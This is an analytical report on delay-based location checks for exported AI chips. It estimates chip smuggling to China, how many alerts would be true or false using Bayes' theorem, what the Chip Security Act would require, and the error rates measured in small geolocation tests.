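# How many true and false alerts would location checks on exported AI chips produce?

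## Location checks, alerts and the two ways they can be wrong

A location check is one attempt to confirm that an exported AI chip is somewhere US export rules allow. AI chips are the processors that data centers use to train and run AI models, and the American company Nvidia designs the best known ones. The United States bars sales of the most advanced chips to China, but smugglers take some there anyway. Congress is close to passing a law that would require exported chips to have some way of showing where they are.

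A location check can fail a chip that never left its licensed data center or pass one that was smuggled. The number of alerts, and how many of them are for chips that really moved, depend on the number of chips, the share that smugglers have diverted, the check's error rates, and how often the operator repeats it.

The tracked fleet is all exported AI chips subject to location checks. A diverted chip is one that someone has moved to a country or user that export rules forbid, and any other chip in the fleet is lawful. A round is one check of every chip in the fleet. An alert is a report that a chip failed a check, or missed enough checks for the operator to flag it.

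### Restricted chips and why people smuggle them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, decides which chips need a license and for which destinations. In January 2026 the department opened the way for sales of Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers. Newsday reported that the approval left out Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and their successor, Rubin.

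The controls also reach countries that nobody wants to cut off. Since November 19, 2026, a rule has required a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, because BIS sees a risk that chips sent there will be sent on to other countries. Customers with a US-headquartered parent are exempt, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary. So a Blackwell server can legally be in Malaysia while a buyer in Shenzhen has no lawful way to get the same machine, which gives smugglers a market.

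The sales chain makes diversion easier. Nvidia sells some chips directly, but many pass through server builders, then distributors, then small resellers around the world. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, point out that Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what a reseller does unless they knew the reseller meant to divert the goods. There are only estimates of how many chips are diverted this way, but the practice is no longer in dispute. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged it at a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, as Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

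Sending inspectors is the obvious remedy, but replicas can fool them. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the men allegedly set out non-working replicas, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, in place of servers that were already gone. An inspector who checked only the stickers would conclude that no servers were missing. Having the chip itself take part in the check is attractive because a replica cannot produce the correct response to a cryptographic challenge.

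### How a delay-based check works

The method that gets most attention relies on the time a message takes to travel. It needs a landmark server, which is a server at a known place that times a chip's replies to bound its distance. One check runs like this:

1. The landmark server sends the chip a fresh challenge, in effect a random number that nobody could have guessed in advance.
2. The chip signs the challenge with a secret key that its maker built into the hardware, and sends the result back. The signature proves which chip answered. Engineers call this step attestation.
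3. The server records the time between sending the challenge and receiving the reply.
4. The operator converts that time into a maximum distance, since no signal outruns light.

If $t$ is the round-trip time and $v$ the fastest speed at which the signal could have traveled, the distance $d$ between chip and landmark obeys

$$d \le \frac{v\,t}{2}$$

The division by two accounts for the message's trip out and back. Light covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond in empty space and roughly 200 in glass fiber.

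Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the chip's license names a data center across the strait in Johor, Malaysia. A reply after 4 milliseconds puts the chip within 400 kilometers by fiber. Mainland China is more than 2,000 kilometers away, so the chip cannot be there and the check passes. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 4,000 kilometers, which includes both Johor and Guangzhou. It might be in Guangzhou, or it might be in Johor behind a congested router or on a network that sends its traffic through Tokyo. Distance sets a minimum delay but no maximum, so a fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow reply is only weak evidence that it is far away.

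A failed location check means that the operator could not rule out that the chip was in a forbidden place, not that anyone found it in China.

Placing landmarks closer to the data centers shrinks the circles. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to tell one country from another, but it can't identify a building or show who is using the chip. If the owner in Johor hands its servers to a forbidden company nearby, those chips count as diverted but will still pass every check.

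A chip can also fail to reply at all. Avellar and Grunewald note that the method works only once someone has installed a chip and connected it to a network, so it offers little during shipping and storage. A check gets no reply when a smuggler keeps a stolen server away from the landmarks, but also when an honest owner has spares on a shelf, a dead circuit board or a strict firewall. The operator has to choose how many missed checks to tolerate before raising an alert. A low limit flags a lot of idle lawful hardware, but raising it gives smugglers more time.

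Choosing the speed $v$ in the formula involves a similar compromise. Internet traffic seldom takes the straight route, so an operator might assume an effective speed of, say, 100 kilometers per millisecond instead of 200, the speed of light in fiber. This halves the radius of each circle and lets many slow but lawful replies pass. But a smuggler in Guangzhou, about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, could use a private and nearly straight fiber line. The chip could then reply in 26 milliseconds, which the operator would read as 1,300 kilometers, well short of China. Avellar and Grunewald list fast private connections among the ways to evade the method, along with taking over a landmark server. Using the full speed of light in fiber prevents evasion through private connections but produces more alerts about chips that never moved.

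The checks are inexpensive to run. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million for developing the chip software and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the landmark network. The main cost is following up on alerts. Avellar and Grunewald propose delay-based checks as a first line of detection, with video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong, so a person has to deal with each alert whether it is true or false.

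### What the Chip Security Act would require

Eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, as Reuters reported in *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The bill would give the government one duty that is relevant here and exporters another.

The Chip Security Act would give the Secretary of Commerce one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported advanced AI chips. In the text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026, the mechanism must, to the greatest extent practicable, allow "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. Timing a chip's replies to a landmark server is one way to comply, but the Act could become law without any landmark servers being built. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, counts about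 four options, including periodic on-site audits, and notes that the Commerce Department would choose among them.

The duty on exporters appears in Huizenga (2025), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, a discussion draft of the Act from August 2025 that predates the committee's text. Anyone holding an export license for these chips would have to tell BIS promptly after obtaining "credible information" that a chip is somewhere other than the licensed location, has gone to another user, or has been tampered with. The draft also specifies that the Secretary need not require a kill switch, so a failed check would not have to disable anything, but would produce information that people would then have to act on.

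In November 2026 negotiators were working on adding the Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it together with two other chip bills. Faisal reported that House and Senate leaders had already accepted the measures, that Scott's approval was the last one needed, and that the full text was due within days. As of December 5, 2026, the Act is still a bill.

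The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told *MIT Technology Review* in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately said that of course they could track the chips, though never in writing. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports his account, which Nvidia did not confirm.

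### Nvidia's own tracking software

Nvidia's products are better evidence on feasibility than the remark to Foster. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a free tool that lets data-center owners monitor their chips and prove the chips' identity and location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes the tool as combining server data with communication delay, so it closely resembles the check described above.

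The software began as an opt-in service, and customers who volunteer to have their chips tracked presumably have the least to hide. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would make the tool mandatory for "neoclouds" (companies whose business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States, but it gave no start date. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, adds that the records are used in BIS audits and that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far.

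### Four outcomes and five rates

A chip is either diverted or lawful, and a check either raises an alert or does not. That makes four outcomes. A small invented fleet shows how they relate: 1,000 chips, of which smugglers have diverted 10. Assume that the check raises an alert for 90% of diverted chips and for 2% of lawful ones. These are round figures for illustration, not measurements of any real system. On average, one round gives:

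| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverted chips | 9 (true alerts) | 1 (missed diversion) | 10 |
| Lawful chips | about 20 (false alerts) | about 970 (correct passes) | 990 |
| Total | about 29 | about 971 | 1,000 |

The diversion rate, also called the base rate, is the share of the fleet that is diverted, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. It can describe the stock of diverted chips at one moment, as it does here, or the new diversions in a period.

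Sensitivity is the chance that a check of a diverted chip raises an alert, here 90%. The false-alarm rate is the chance that a check of a lawful chip raises an alert, here 2%. Specificity is one minus the false-alarm rate, so 98%. All three are properties of the check, so they don't depend on how many smugglers there are, at least as long as the smugglers use the same methods.

Precision is the share of alerts that concern diverted chips. In the example it is 9 out of about 29, or 31%. Investigators want this number because they start from an alert and do not yet know whether the chip was diverted. It is much lower than the 90% most people would expect from a check that catches 90% of diverted chips and clears 98% of lawful ones. More than two alerts in three are false because there are 99 lawful chips for every diverted one, so the 2% of lawful chips that trigger alerts outnumber the 90%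 of diverted chips that do.

With $p$ for the diversion rate, $s$ for sensitivity and $f$ for the false-alarm rate,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)\,f}$$

This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The same relation is easier to use as a ratio of true to false alerts:

$$\frac{\text{true alerts}}{\text{false alerts}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{s}{f}$$

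The second factor, $s/f$, is 90 divided by 2, or 45. An alert therefore multiplies the odds of diversion by 45, which is strong evidence by most standards. But the odds start at 1 to 99, so an alert raises them only to 45 to 99, and diversion is still less likely than not.

Small changes in the false-alarm rate or the share of chips diverted can change precision a lot. If the false-alarm rate fell from 2% to 0.1%, the 990 lawful chips would produce about one false alert instead of 20, and precision would rise to 90%. If the rate stayed at 2% but smugglers had taken only one chip in the thousand, the same check would have a precision of about 4%. Improving sensitivity has much less effect, because a check that caught every diverted chip would find 10 instead of 9 and still produce the 20 false alerts.

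Overall accuracy, which vendors of detection systems often quote, doesn't help either. The check in the example gives the right result for 98% of chips, but a check that never raised an alert would be right for 99%.

A false alert is one about a lawful chip, even if nothing malfunctioned. The Johor chip did take 40 milliseconds to reply, and the operator was right that this delay did not rule out China. The alert was still false, because the chip was in Johor, where it was allowed to be.

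This complicates the exporter's duty to report. Huizenga's draft does not define "credible information", and an exporter with the example fleet would have 29 alerts after a single round. About 9 would be true, but the exporter could not tell from the alerts alone which ones. Reporting all 29 would send BIS about 20 false alerts, while waiting for better evidence would give whoever holds the other 9 chips more time to use them.

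## The share of chips that is diverted

Nobody has measured what share of exported AI chips is smuggled, and the 1% in the hypothetical fleet of 1,000 chips was an assumption. For a real fleet, the share has to be estimated by dividing the number of chips smuggled by the number the checks would cover, and both numbers are uncertain. Three groups have published estimates of the smuggling, and Nvidia's sales disclosures and customs records give a rough idea of the fleet's size.

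All three estimates count only chips physically moved into China. They leave out chips that went to Russia or stayed in Malaysia with a forbidden company. They also leave out chips in foreign data centers that Chinese companies rent, which is generally legal.

### How many chips smugglers took

The other estimates build on one from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that about 140,000 AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024. The CNAS researchers used a Monte Carlo simulation. They gave each unknown quantity a range of plausible values, drew a random value from every range, calculated the total, and repeated this many times. They modeled two smuggling methods. In the first, shell companies buy fairly small batches from resellers in third countries and send them on. In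 the second, smugglers set up a real cloud company as a front, buy large volumes directly from server builders or chip makers, and send on a portion.

CNAS took the order sizes and the number of front companies from reported cases where possible, but there were few cases. The 90% interval runs from about 17,000 chips to 772,000, a factor of 45. As a cruder check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers' claims about their stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

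*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, extended the estimate to 2025. It gives its results in H100-equivalents. A chip's value in H100-equivalents is the peak number of 8-bit operations it can perform per second, divided by the same figure for Nvidia's H100. The newer B200 counts as about 2.5 and the older A100 as about 0.3.

ChinaTalk's simulation gave a median of 312,000 H100-equivalents smuggled in 2025, with a 90% interval from 176,000 to 565,000. Adding CNAS's figure of 140,000 for 2024 gives a two-year total of 452,000. The 2025 median was originally 240,000, but the author raised the lower bound on smuggling after US prosecutors brought the Super Micro case, and the median rose by 30%.

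The most detailed estimate is in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI. Every smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain and then be supplied to a user in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total separately at each of these two points.

### Counting from the export side

The count of diverted chips starts from indictments and news investigations. Epoch AI lists twelve alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The cases involving Super Micro and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, account for more than four-fifths of the chips.

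The researchers then reduce this total because some allegations may be false or inflated, and some of the missing chips may never have reached China. Next, they raise it by dividing by a detection rate, the share of all smuggling that journalists and prosecutors have found. Nobody knows that share, so they use a median of 25%, with a 90% interval of 10% to 80% (a footnote gives 10% to 60%). They base this partly on analogies with tax evasion, where they put detection at 25%, and corporate fraud, where they put it at 33%.

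The total depends heavily on the guessed detection rate. Suppose that 130,000 H100-equivalents from the list really reached China, a round number chosen to come close to the published result. The total would then be 1.3 million at a detection rate of 10%, 520,000 at 25%, and about 160,000 at 80%. Epoch AI's estimate for this route is 530,000, with an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the detection rate alone could account for nearly all of the spread.

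Jacob Feldgoise, who studied chip tracking at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, made a similar point in an interview with Tavenner, *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026). The true total is twice the known amount if half of all smuggling stays hidden, and ten times the known amount if 90% does.

### Counting from the Chinese side

The resale count is the number of vendors selling restricted chips in China multiplied by the number of chips each sells in a year. The vendor numbers come from news reports. *The Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors in 2024 and spoke to 25 of them, while *The New York Times* found nearly 100 shops and spoke to 11.

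For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 vendors, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips, with both ranges taken from CNAS. The geometric midpoints of those ranges are about 75 vendors and 1,560 chips per vendor, which gives a total of about 118,000 chips. Some buyers arrange their own smuggling without a vendor. If vendors handle 82% of the trade, which is the researchers' median guess, the total rises to about 144,000. The actual simulation also lets a few vendors be far larger than the rest, which raises the total. For part of 2025, it allows for a single vendor selling at a rate of 40,000 chips a year, because *Financial Times* reporting had found an operation of roughly that size.

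This route gives 700,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. The researchers average the two simulations, giving more weight to the diversion side, and reach 660,000, with an interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. They note that averaging narrows the interval and raises the median. The narrowing would be fully justified only if the errors in the two routes were independent. But both routes depend on what reporters happened to find, and five of the twelve cases appear in the evidence for both, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

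The table gives medians, with 90% intervals in brackets. The single-year medians do not add up exactly to the cumulative medians because the distributions are skewed.

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | from CNAS | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | none | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| Chips, through 2025 | none | 378,000 (191,000–1.01 million) | 466,000 (211,000–1.09 million) |
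| H100-equivalents, through 2025 | none | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

### How far to trust the totals

The three columns share a lot of material, so they are closer to one estimate with two revisions than to three independent estimates. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, and Epoch AI's resale route reuses CNAS's ranges.

Customs records are a more independent check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At roughly $31,000 per chip, the price implied by the alleged Super Micro shipments, the $3.2 billion gap would correspond to about 100,000 chips through Malaysia alone. Some servers contain no AI chips, and trade statistics also disagree for innocent reasons,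 but a gap this large fits a total in the hundreds of thousands better than one in the tens of thousands.

Searches for individual shipments find far fewer diverted chips. C4ADS (2026), a research nonprofit, found 56 restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese procurement records, bought by universities and research institutes over about half a year. It also found 50 shipments worth $13.4 million in trade data, which might be 400 or 500 chips. C4ADS says these findings almost certainly understate the true volume. They come from documents that name the chip, and smugglers have a strong reason to leave the name out.

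News since April 2026 gives reasons both to lower and to raise the estimate. Megaspeed's missing chips made up 111,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents on the list of alleged cases. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, recounts that Nvidia has since said it found "substantially" all of them in other warehouses, and that Megaspeed denies smuggling. But he also cites a report by The Information that one network of Chinese companies moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. That would be more than all twelve cases on the list combined, though some of the chips may be counted in both.

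Epoch AI seems too confident in calling it "almost certain" that the true total exceeds 300,000 H100-equivalents. Its diversion route alone has a lower bound of 180,000, and the largest uncertain item on the list has become more doubtful.

Smuggling may be much lower in 2026 than in 2025. Erich Grunewald, who also worked on the CNAS estimate, forecast that smugglers would bring in about 20,000 B300-equivalents during 2026, with a range from 2,000 to 100,000. If the B300, a recent Nvidia chip, counts for 2.5 H100s, as the closely related B200 does, then 20,000 B300s are about 50,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a tenth of Epoch AI's median of 480,000 for 2025.

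The forecast also put legal sales of Nvidia's H200 at about 60% of the computing power that China acquired in 2026, or about 480,000 H200s at the same conversion. In November Grunewald estimated that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China under the new licenses. Chinese buyers who did not get the legal chips they expected still have a reason to buy smuggled ones, so the forecast for smuggling may be too low. However, the authorities have broken up several large smuggling operations.

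### How many chips there are

Nvidia has disclosed more about its sales than its competitors have. Its chief executive said in late 2025 that it had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 6 million of the newer Blackwells through October, excluding China. Epoch AI explains that the Blackwell figure counts the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately, so Nvidia had shipped 3 million Blackwells and 7 million chips in total. Epoch AI's own model, which divides Nvidia's revenue by estimated prices, gives 6.8 million.

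Smuggled chips should be in this count, because on paper their first buyers were outside China. Dividing the cumulative estimate by Nvidia's total gives

$$\frac{466{,}000}{7{,}000{,}000} \approx 6.7\%$$

with a range from 3% to 16% if only the smuggling estimate varies. The match is loose. The numerator runs two months longer and includes some older A100s, which Nvidia's figure leaves out.

But most of the 7 million chips never left the United States, and location checks would apply only to exported ones. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The remaining 18% is a fifth of the total outside China. If Nvidia's chips followed the same pattern, about 1.4 million of them were outside both the United States and China by October 2025.

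If 466,000 of 1.4 million exported chips were diverted, the share would be a third, which is high enough to cast doubt on the inputs. The regional shares measure computing power rather than chips, and they cover all makers, including Google and Amazon, which may keep more of their own chips at home than Nvidia's customers do. Nvidia's exports could easily be twice as large as this method suggests. But because smugglers draw mainly on exported chips, the diversion rate among exports must be well above the rate among all chips worldwide.

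Ownership data can't establish what share of exported chips is diverted. Five American companies hold about 71% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, but they also build data centers abroad, and the chips inside count as exports. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* doesn't track where chips are located, and its figures for Chinese owners leave out smuggled chips.

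From here on, this report assumes a tracked fleet of 5 million chips, about 50 times the number that Nvidia's own tracking tool covers so far. That size is plausible for the next few years. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The number of chips grows more slowly because each one gets more powerful. If the number of exported chips doubled every year from 1.4 million in late 2025, it would pass 5 million during 2027.

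The tracked fleet might not include all of them. If a law applied only to new exports, the fleet would start empty and grow gradually. Sales figures also include chips that cannot respond to a check. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips once they are delivered, even if nobody has installed them, and does not subtract those that owners have retired.

### Chips and computing power

Epoch AI's smuggling report also says that smuggled chips made up roughly 3% of the world's AI computing power. This does not contradict the 7% figure. The 3% comes from dividing 660,000 H100-equivalents by a world stock of about 20 million, a total that ChinaTalk also uses.

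Dividing a number of chips by a number of H100-equivalents, or the reverse, gives a meaningless share, because a B200 is one chip but 2.5 H100-equivalents. For example, dividing 660,000 H100-equivalents by Nvidia's 7 million chips gives 9.4%, and dividing 466,000 chips by 20 million H100-equivalents gives 2.3%.

The difference in units explains only a small part of the gap between 7% and 3%. If each Hopper counts as one H100 and each Blackwell as 2.5, Nvidia's 7 million chips equal 11.5 million H100s, and the smuggled share falls from 6.7% to 5.7%. It falls because the smuggled mix is somewhat older, averaging 1.4 H100-equivalents per chip compared with 1.6 for Nvidia's sales. The rest of the gap is due to the world stock also including Google's, Amazon's and Huawei's chips, and those Nvidia sold legally to China.

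How serious the smuggling sounds also depends on what the chips are compared with. They make up 3% of the world's computing power but, on Epoch AI's median estimate, about a third of China's. Nvidia's description of the smuggling as "a drop in the bucket", quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, might fit only the global share.

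The chip is the right unit for counting alerts, because a location check tests one chip at a time and a fast chip produces no more alerts than a slow one.

### Already diverted and newly diverted

The 466,000 chips are a stock, everything that smugglers had taken by the end of 2025. The 280,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates for 2025 are a flow, the number newly diverted within a year. Spread evenly, the flow comes to

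$$\frac{280{,}000}{365} \approx 767 \text{ chips a day}$$

That is about 0.015% of a fleet of 5 million chips each day. The interval around the yearly estimate, 110,000 to 751,000 chips, equals about 300 to 2,060 a day.

If all 466,000 previously smuggled chips belonged to the fleet of 5 million, 9.3% of the fleet would be diverted at the time of the first check. If the inspectors then found and removed every diverted chip and checked again the next day, they would be looking only for newly diverted chips. There would be 767 of these on average, about 600 times fewer than at the first check.

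Starting from a fleet with no diverted chips, the stock after $t$ days is simply the daily flow times $t$, as long as nobody recovers any. With $N$ for the size of the fleet and $a$ for the number of chips diverted per day, the diversion rate is

$$p = \frac{a\,t}{N}$$

If smugglers divert 767 chips a day from a fleet of 5 million, the diverted share reaches 0.1% after about a week, 1% after 65 days and 5.6% after a year. Real smuggling is less steady than this, since one front company can divert thousands of chips in a single shipment. If the fleet doubled while smugglers still took 767 chips a day, each day's diversions would be half as large a share of the fleet.

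Grunewald's forecast implies a much slower rise. If smugglers took only B300s, 20,000 a year would be 55 chips a day, and the diversion rate after a year would be 0.4%. The low and high ends of the forecast's range give rates of 0.04% and 2%.

### Why a tracked fleet may have a different rate

All of these estimates describe a world almost without location checks, and there are several reasons why the rate among tracked chips could differ.

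Chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 may never enter the tracked fleet, because the owner of a smuggled server in Shenzhen will not volunteer to install the software or connect to a landmark server. If tracking started with new exports, the existing stock of 466,000 chips would not count, and the diverted share would start near zero. The government could instead require owners to enroll every chip exported since, say, 2023. Smuggled chips would then be among the unenrolled chips, along with those that honest owners had scrapped, resold or lost track of.

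Tracked chips are riskier to divert, so some smugglers would give up and others would look for older chips without the software. CNAS recommended location checks partly because they would show how much smuggling there is, but the checks would also change that amount. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the checks would raise smugglers' costs and deter some of them, though "exactly how much is unknowable".

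Deterrence lowers the share of alerts that are true, because fewer chips are diverted. If a program deterred nine in ten smugglers, investigators would get a tenth as many true alerts but nearly as many false ones. To them, the program would look like it was failing. They would have trouble telling whether smugglers had been deterred or had learned to pass the checks, because true alerts would become rare in either case.

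The rate could also be higher than the world averages suggest. Exported chips are the easiest for smugglers to reach, and a program that began with the riskiest customers would cover more diverted chips per thousand than one that covered every customer.

### The rates assumed from here on

A single best guess would be misleading, so the calculations below use three assumed diversion rates for the fleet of 5 million chips. The last column shows how long smugglers would take to divert each share at the pace Epoch AI estimates for 2025.

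| Assumed diversion rate | Diverted chips | Time at 767 chips a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5,000 | about 7 days |
| 1% | 50,000 | about 65 days |
| 5% | 250,000 | about 326 days |

The lowest rate suits a new fleet, or one in which deterrence works well. At 1%, the fleet would contain as many diverted chips as Nvidia's auditors at first failed to find at Megaspeed. The 5% rate is close to what a year of smuggling at the 2025 pace would produce if nobody recovered any chips. A year of smuggling at the top of Epoch AI's interval would bring the rate to 15%, so the actual rate could exceed 5%. But false alerts are a bigger problem at the low end of the range.

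## How often a location check is wrong

The calculations for the fleet of 5 million chips assume that a check raises an alert for 90% of diverted chips and for 2%, 0.1% or 0.001% of lawful ones. Only the 2% false-alarm rate is close to anything researchers have measured, and their measurements were on ordinary computers and web servers. The two lower rates are assumptions about how well a mature system might work.

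Nobody seems to have published an error rate for a real fleet of AI chips. Nvidia presumably has the data, since its tool covers more than 100,000 of them, but The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* describes the tool's accuracy only as comparable to other internet services. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* mentions a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100. This is evidence that the chips can answer a landmark server, but not that the answers are rarely misleading. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as "High" but its maturity as "Novel", their label for methods that nobody yet uses to verify export controls. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concludes that timing checks are feasible but have "significant shortcomings" that have received too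 little attention. CSET recommends letting industry try different methods before BIS decides whether to mandate one.

### Three small tests

The largest and oldest test is in *CPV*, by Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot. In April 2013, they tested a method called Client Presence Verification using 80 computers in the United States and Canada that belonged to PlanetLab, a research network. They picked three computers at a time as landmarks, forming a triangle on the map. Every other computer then claimed to be at the triangle's center, whether or not it was inside the triangle.

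The method tests whether a point is inside a triangle. Lines from the point to the three corners form three smaller triangles, whose areas add up to the area of the big triangle if the point is inside it and to more if the point is outside. The researchers used delays in place of distances, measured each computer 600 times, and accepted its claim if the excess area was within a tolerance in enough of those measurements.

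Across 34 triangles there were 146 true claims and 2,301 false ones. The method rejected 12.3% of the true claims, which would be false alarms in a location check, and accepted 9% of the false ones, which would be missed diversions. The better-known figures, 2% and 1.1%, leave out computers that were inside a triangle but close to its edge (nearer than a tenth of that side's length). Leaving them out is defensible because an operator can often place landmarks so that a data center is well inside the triangle, though this is harder near a border or a coast.

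A bigger problem is that the researchers chose the tolerance and the pass mark separately for each triangle, already knowing which claims were true. In one triangle, a computer inside passed 84% of its measurements and one less than 50 kilometers outside passed 20%, so any pass mark between those two figures separated them. With about four true claims per triangle and two settings to adjust, it was not hard to find settings that fit. A real operator would have to choose the settings first and then apply them to other chips, and would probably make more mistakes.

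The method accepted 3% of false claims even when the computer was more than 200 kilometers from its claimed location. Taking 10 measurements per computer instead of 600 roughly doubled the error rates, to 4.1% for false alarms and 2.1% for missed false claims, according to *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (Abdou and van Oorschot, 2018).

The same two researchers tested a related method, Server Location Verification, on university websites (Abdou and van Oorschot, 2016, *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning*). They picked 94 sites at random, dropped 11 that ran on cloud services, and assumed that the other 83 ran on campus. They used 20 PlanetLab computers in North America as landmarks. The method wrongly rejected two of the 83 sites (2.4%). Both were in a region with few landmarks, and one very slow landmark contributed to both errors.

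They then checked 100 websites in Europe, eastern Asia, Latin America and Oceania against triangles too far away to contain them. The method rejected all 100, but the researchers attribute the 0% false acceptance rate to limited testing. The test was also easy, since a server in Oceania is unlikely to appear to be in North America.

Only the third test involved AI chips. For *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) rented GPUs, the kind of chip that Nvidia sells for AI, and timed their connections to public landmarks in June 2026. For a machine in Sofia, 30 landmarks replied, and the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 kilometers. Alpay and Alpay report that this ruled out 9 of 11 false locations, but their table lists only ten, of which only Reykjavik passed. The eleventh may be Sofia itself, counted by mistake. With 169 landmarks, they placed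 another GPU, a B200, within 44 kilometers of its stated data center and rejected all 11 false locations.

Those false locations were points on a map, and nobody moved a chip to any of them. The researchers compared each point with one set of measurements from one machine. They tested three GPUs for false alarms, and all three passed.

| Test | Date | True claims rejected | False claims accepted |
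|---|---|---|---|
| Client Presence Verification, all computers | April 2013 | 12.3% of 146 | 9% of 2,301 |
| The same, without computers near an edge | April 2013 | 2% | 1.1% of 2,301 |
| Server Location Verification | 2016 | 2.4% (2 of 83) | 0 of 100 |
| Cloud GPU, 30 landmarks | June 2026 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 11, as reported |
| Cloud GPUs, 167 and 169 landmarks | June 2026 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 22 |

### Why lawful chips fail

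In *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Brass and Aarne imagine a landmark server in Osaka and use average internet delays between real cities. A signal from a chip in Tokyo takes 4.665 milliseconds one way. At a signal speed of 200 kilometers per millisecond, the chip is at most 933 kilometers from Osaka, too close to be in China, so the check succeeds. A signal from Shanghai takes 24.24 milliseconds, so the chip could be up to 4,848 kilometers away, and the operator can't rule out China.

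The Tokyo chip passes only narrowly, though. The nearest part of China, in the northeast beside Russia and North Korea, is a little under 1,000 kilometers from Osaka. If the signal took half a millisecond longer each way, the radius would grow to 1,033 kilometers and the chip would fail the check even though it hadn't moved.

Much larger delays are common. According to IAPS, the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. A reply after 356 milliseconds places a chip within 35,600 kilometers, but no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometers apart, so the check could not rule out any location.

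Delay can even depend on direction. Abdou and colleagues sent messages between two computers about 950 kilometers apart and found a median delay of 30 milliseconds one way and 16 milliseconds the other. An operator who halved the round trip would estimate a one-way delay of 23 milliseconds, which converts to 4,600 kilometers.

Some of this delay comes from temporary congestion. Server Location Verification subtracts 5 milliseconds from each round trip between a landmark and a website to allow for slow local connections. Congestion varies with traffic, as the forum post *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* points out, so a fixed allowance can't account for it. Taking the fastest of about 20 replies removes many brief delays.

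Where networks are less developed, internet providers sometimes send domestic traffic through other countries. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a later proposal that builds on Brass and Aarne's work of the same title, warns of these detours and of private company networks that add delay. A lawful data center on such a long route would look distant every time it was checked.

Faulty records can cause false alarms too. One of the 169 landmarks that timed the B200 replied in under a millisecond, which is physically impossible from its distant registered position. Alpay and Alpay discarded it as mislocated. If they had trusted its registered position, the check would have rejected the GPU's true location.

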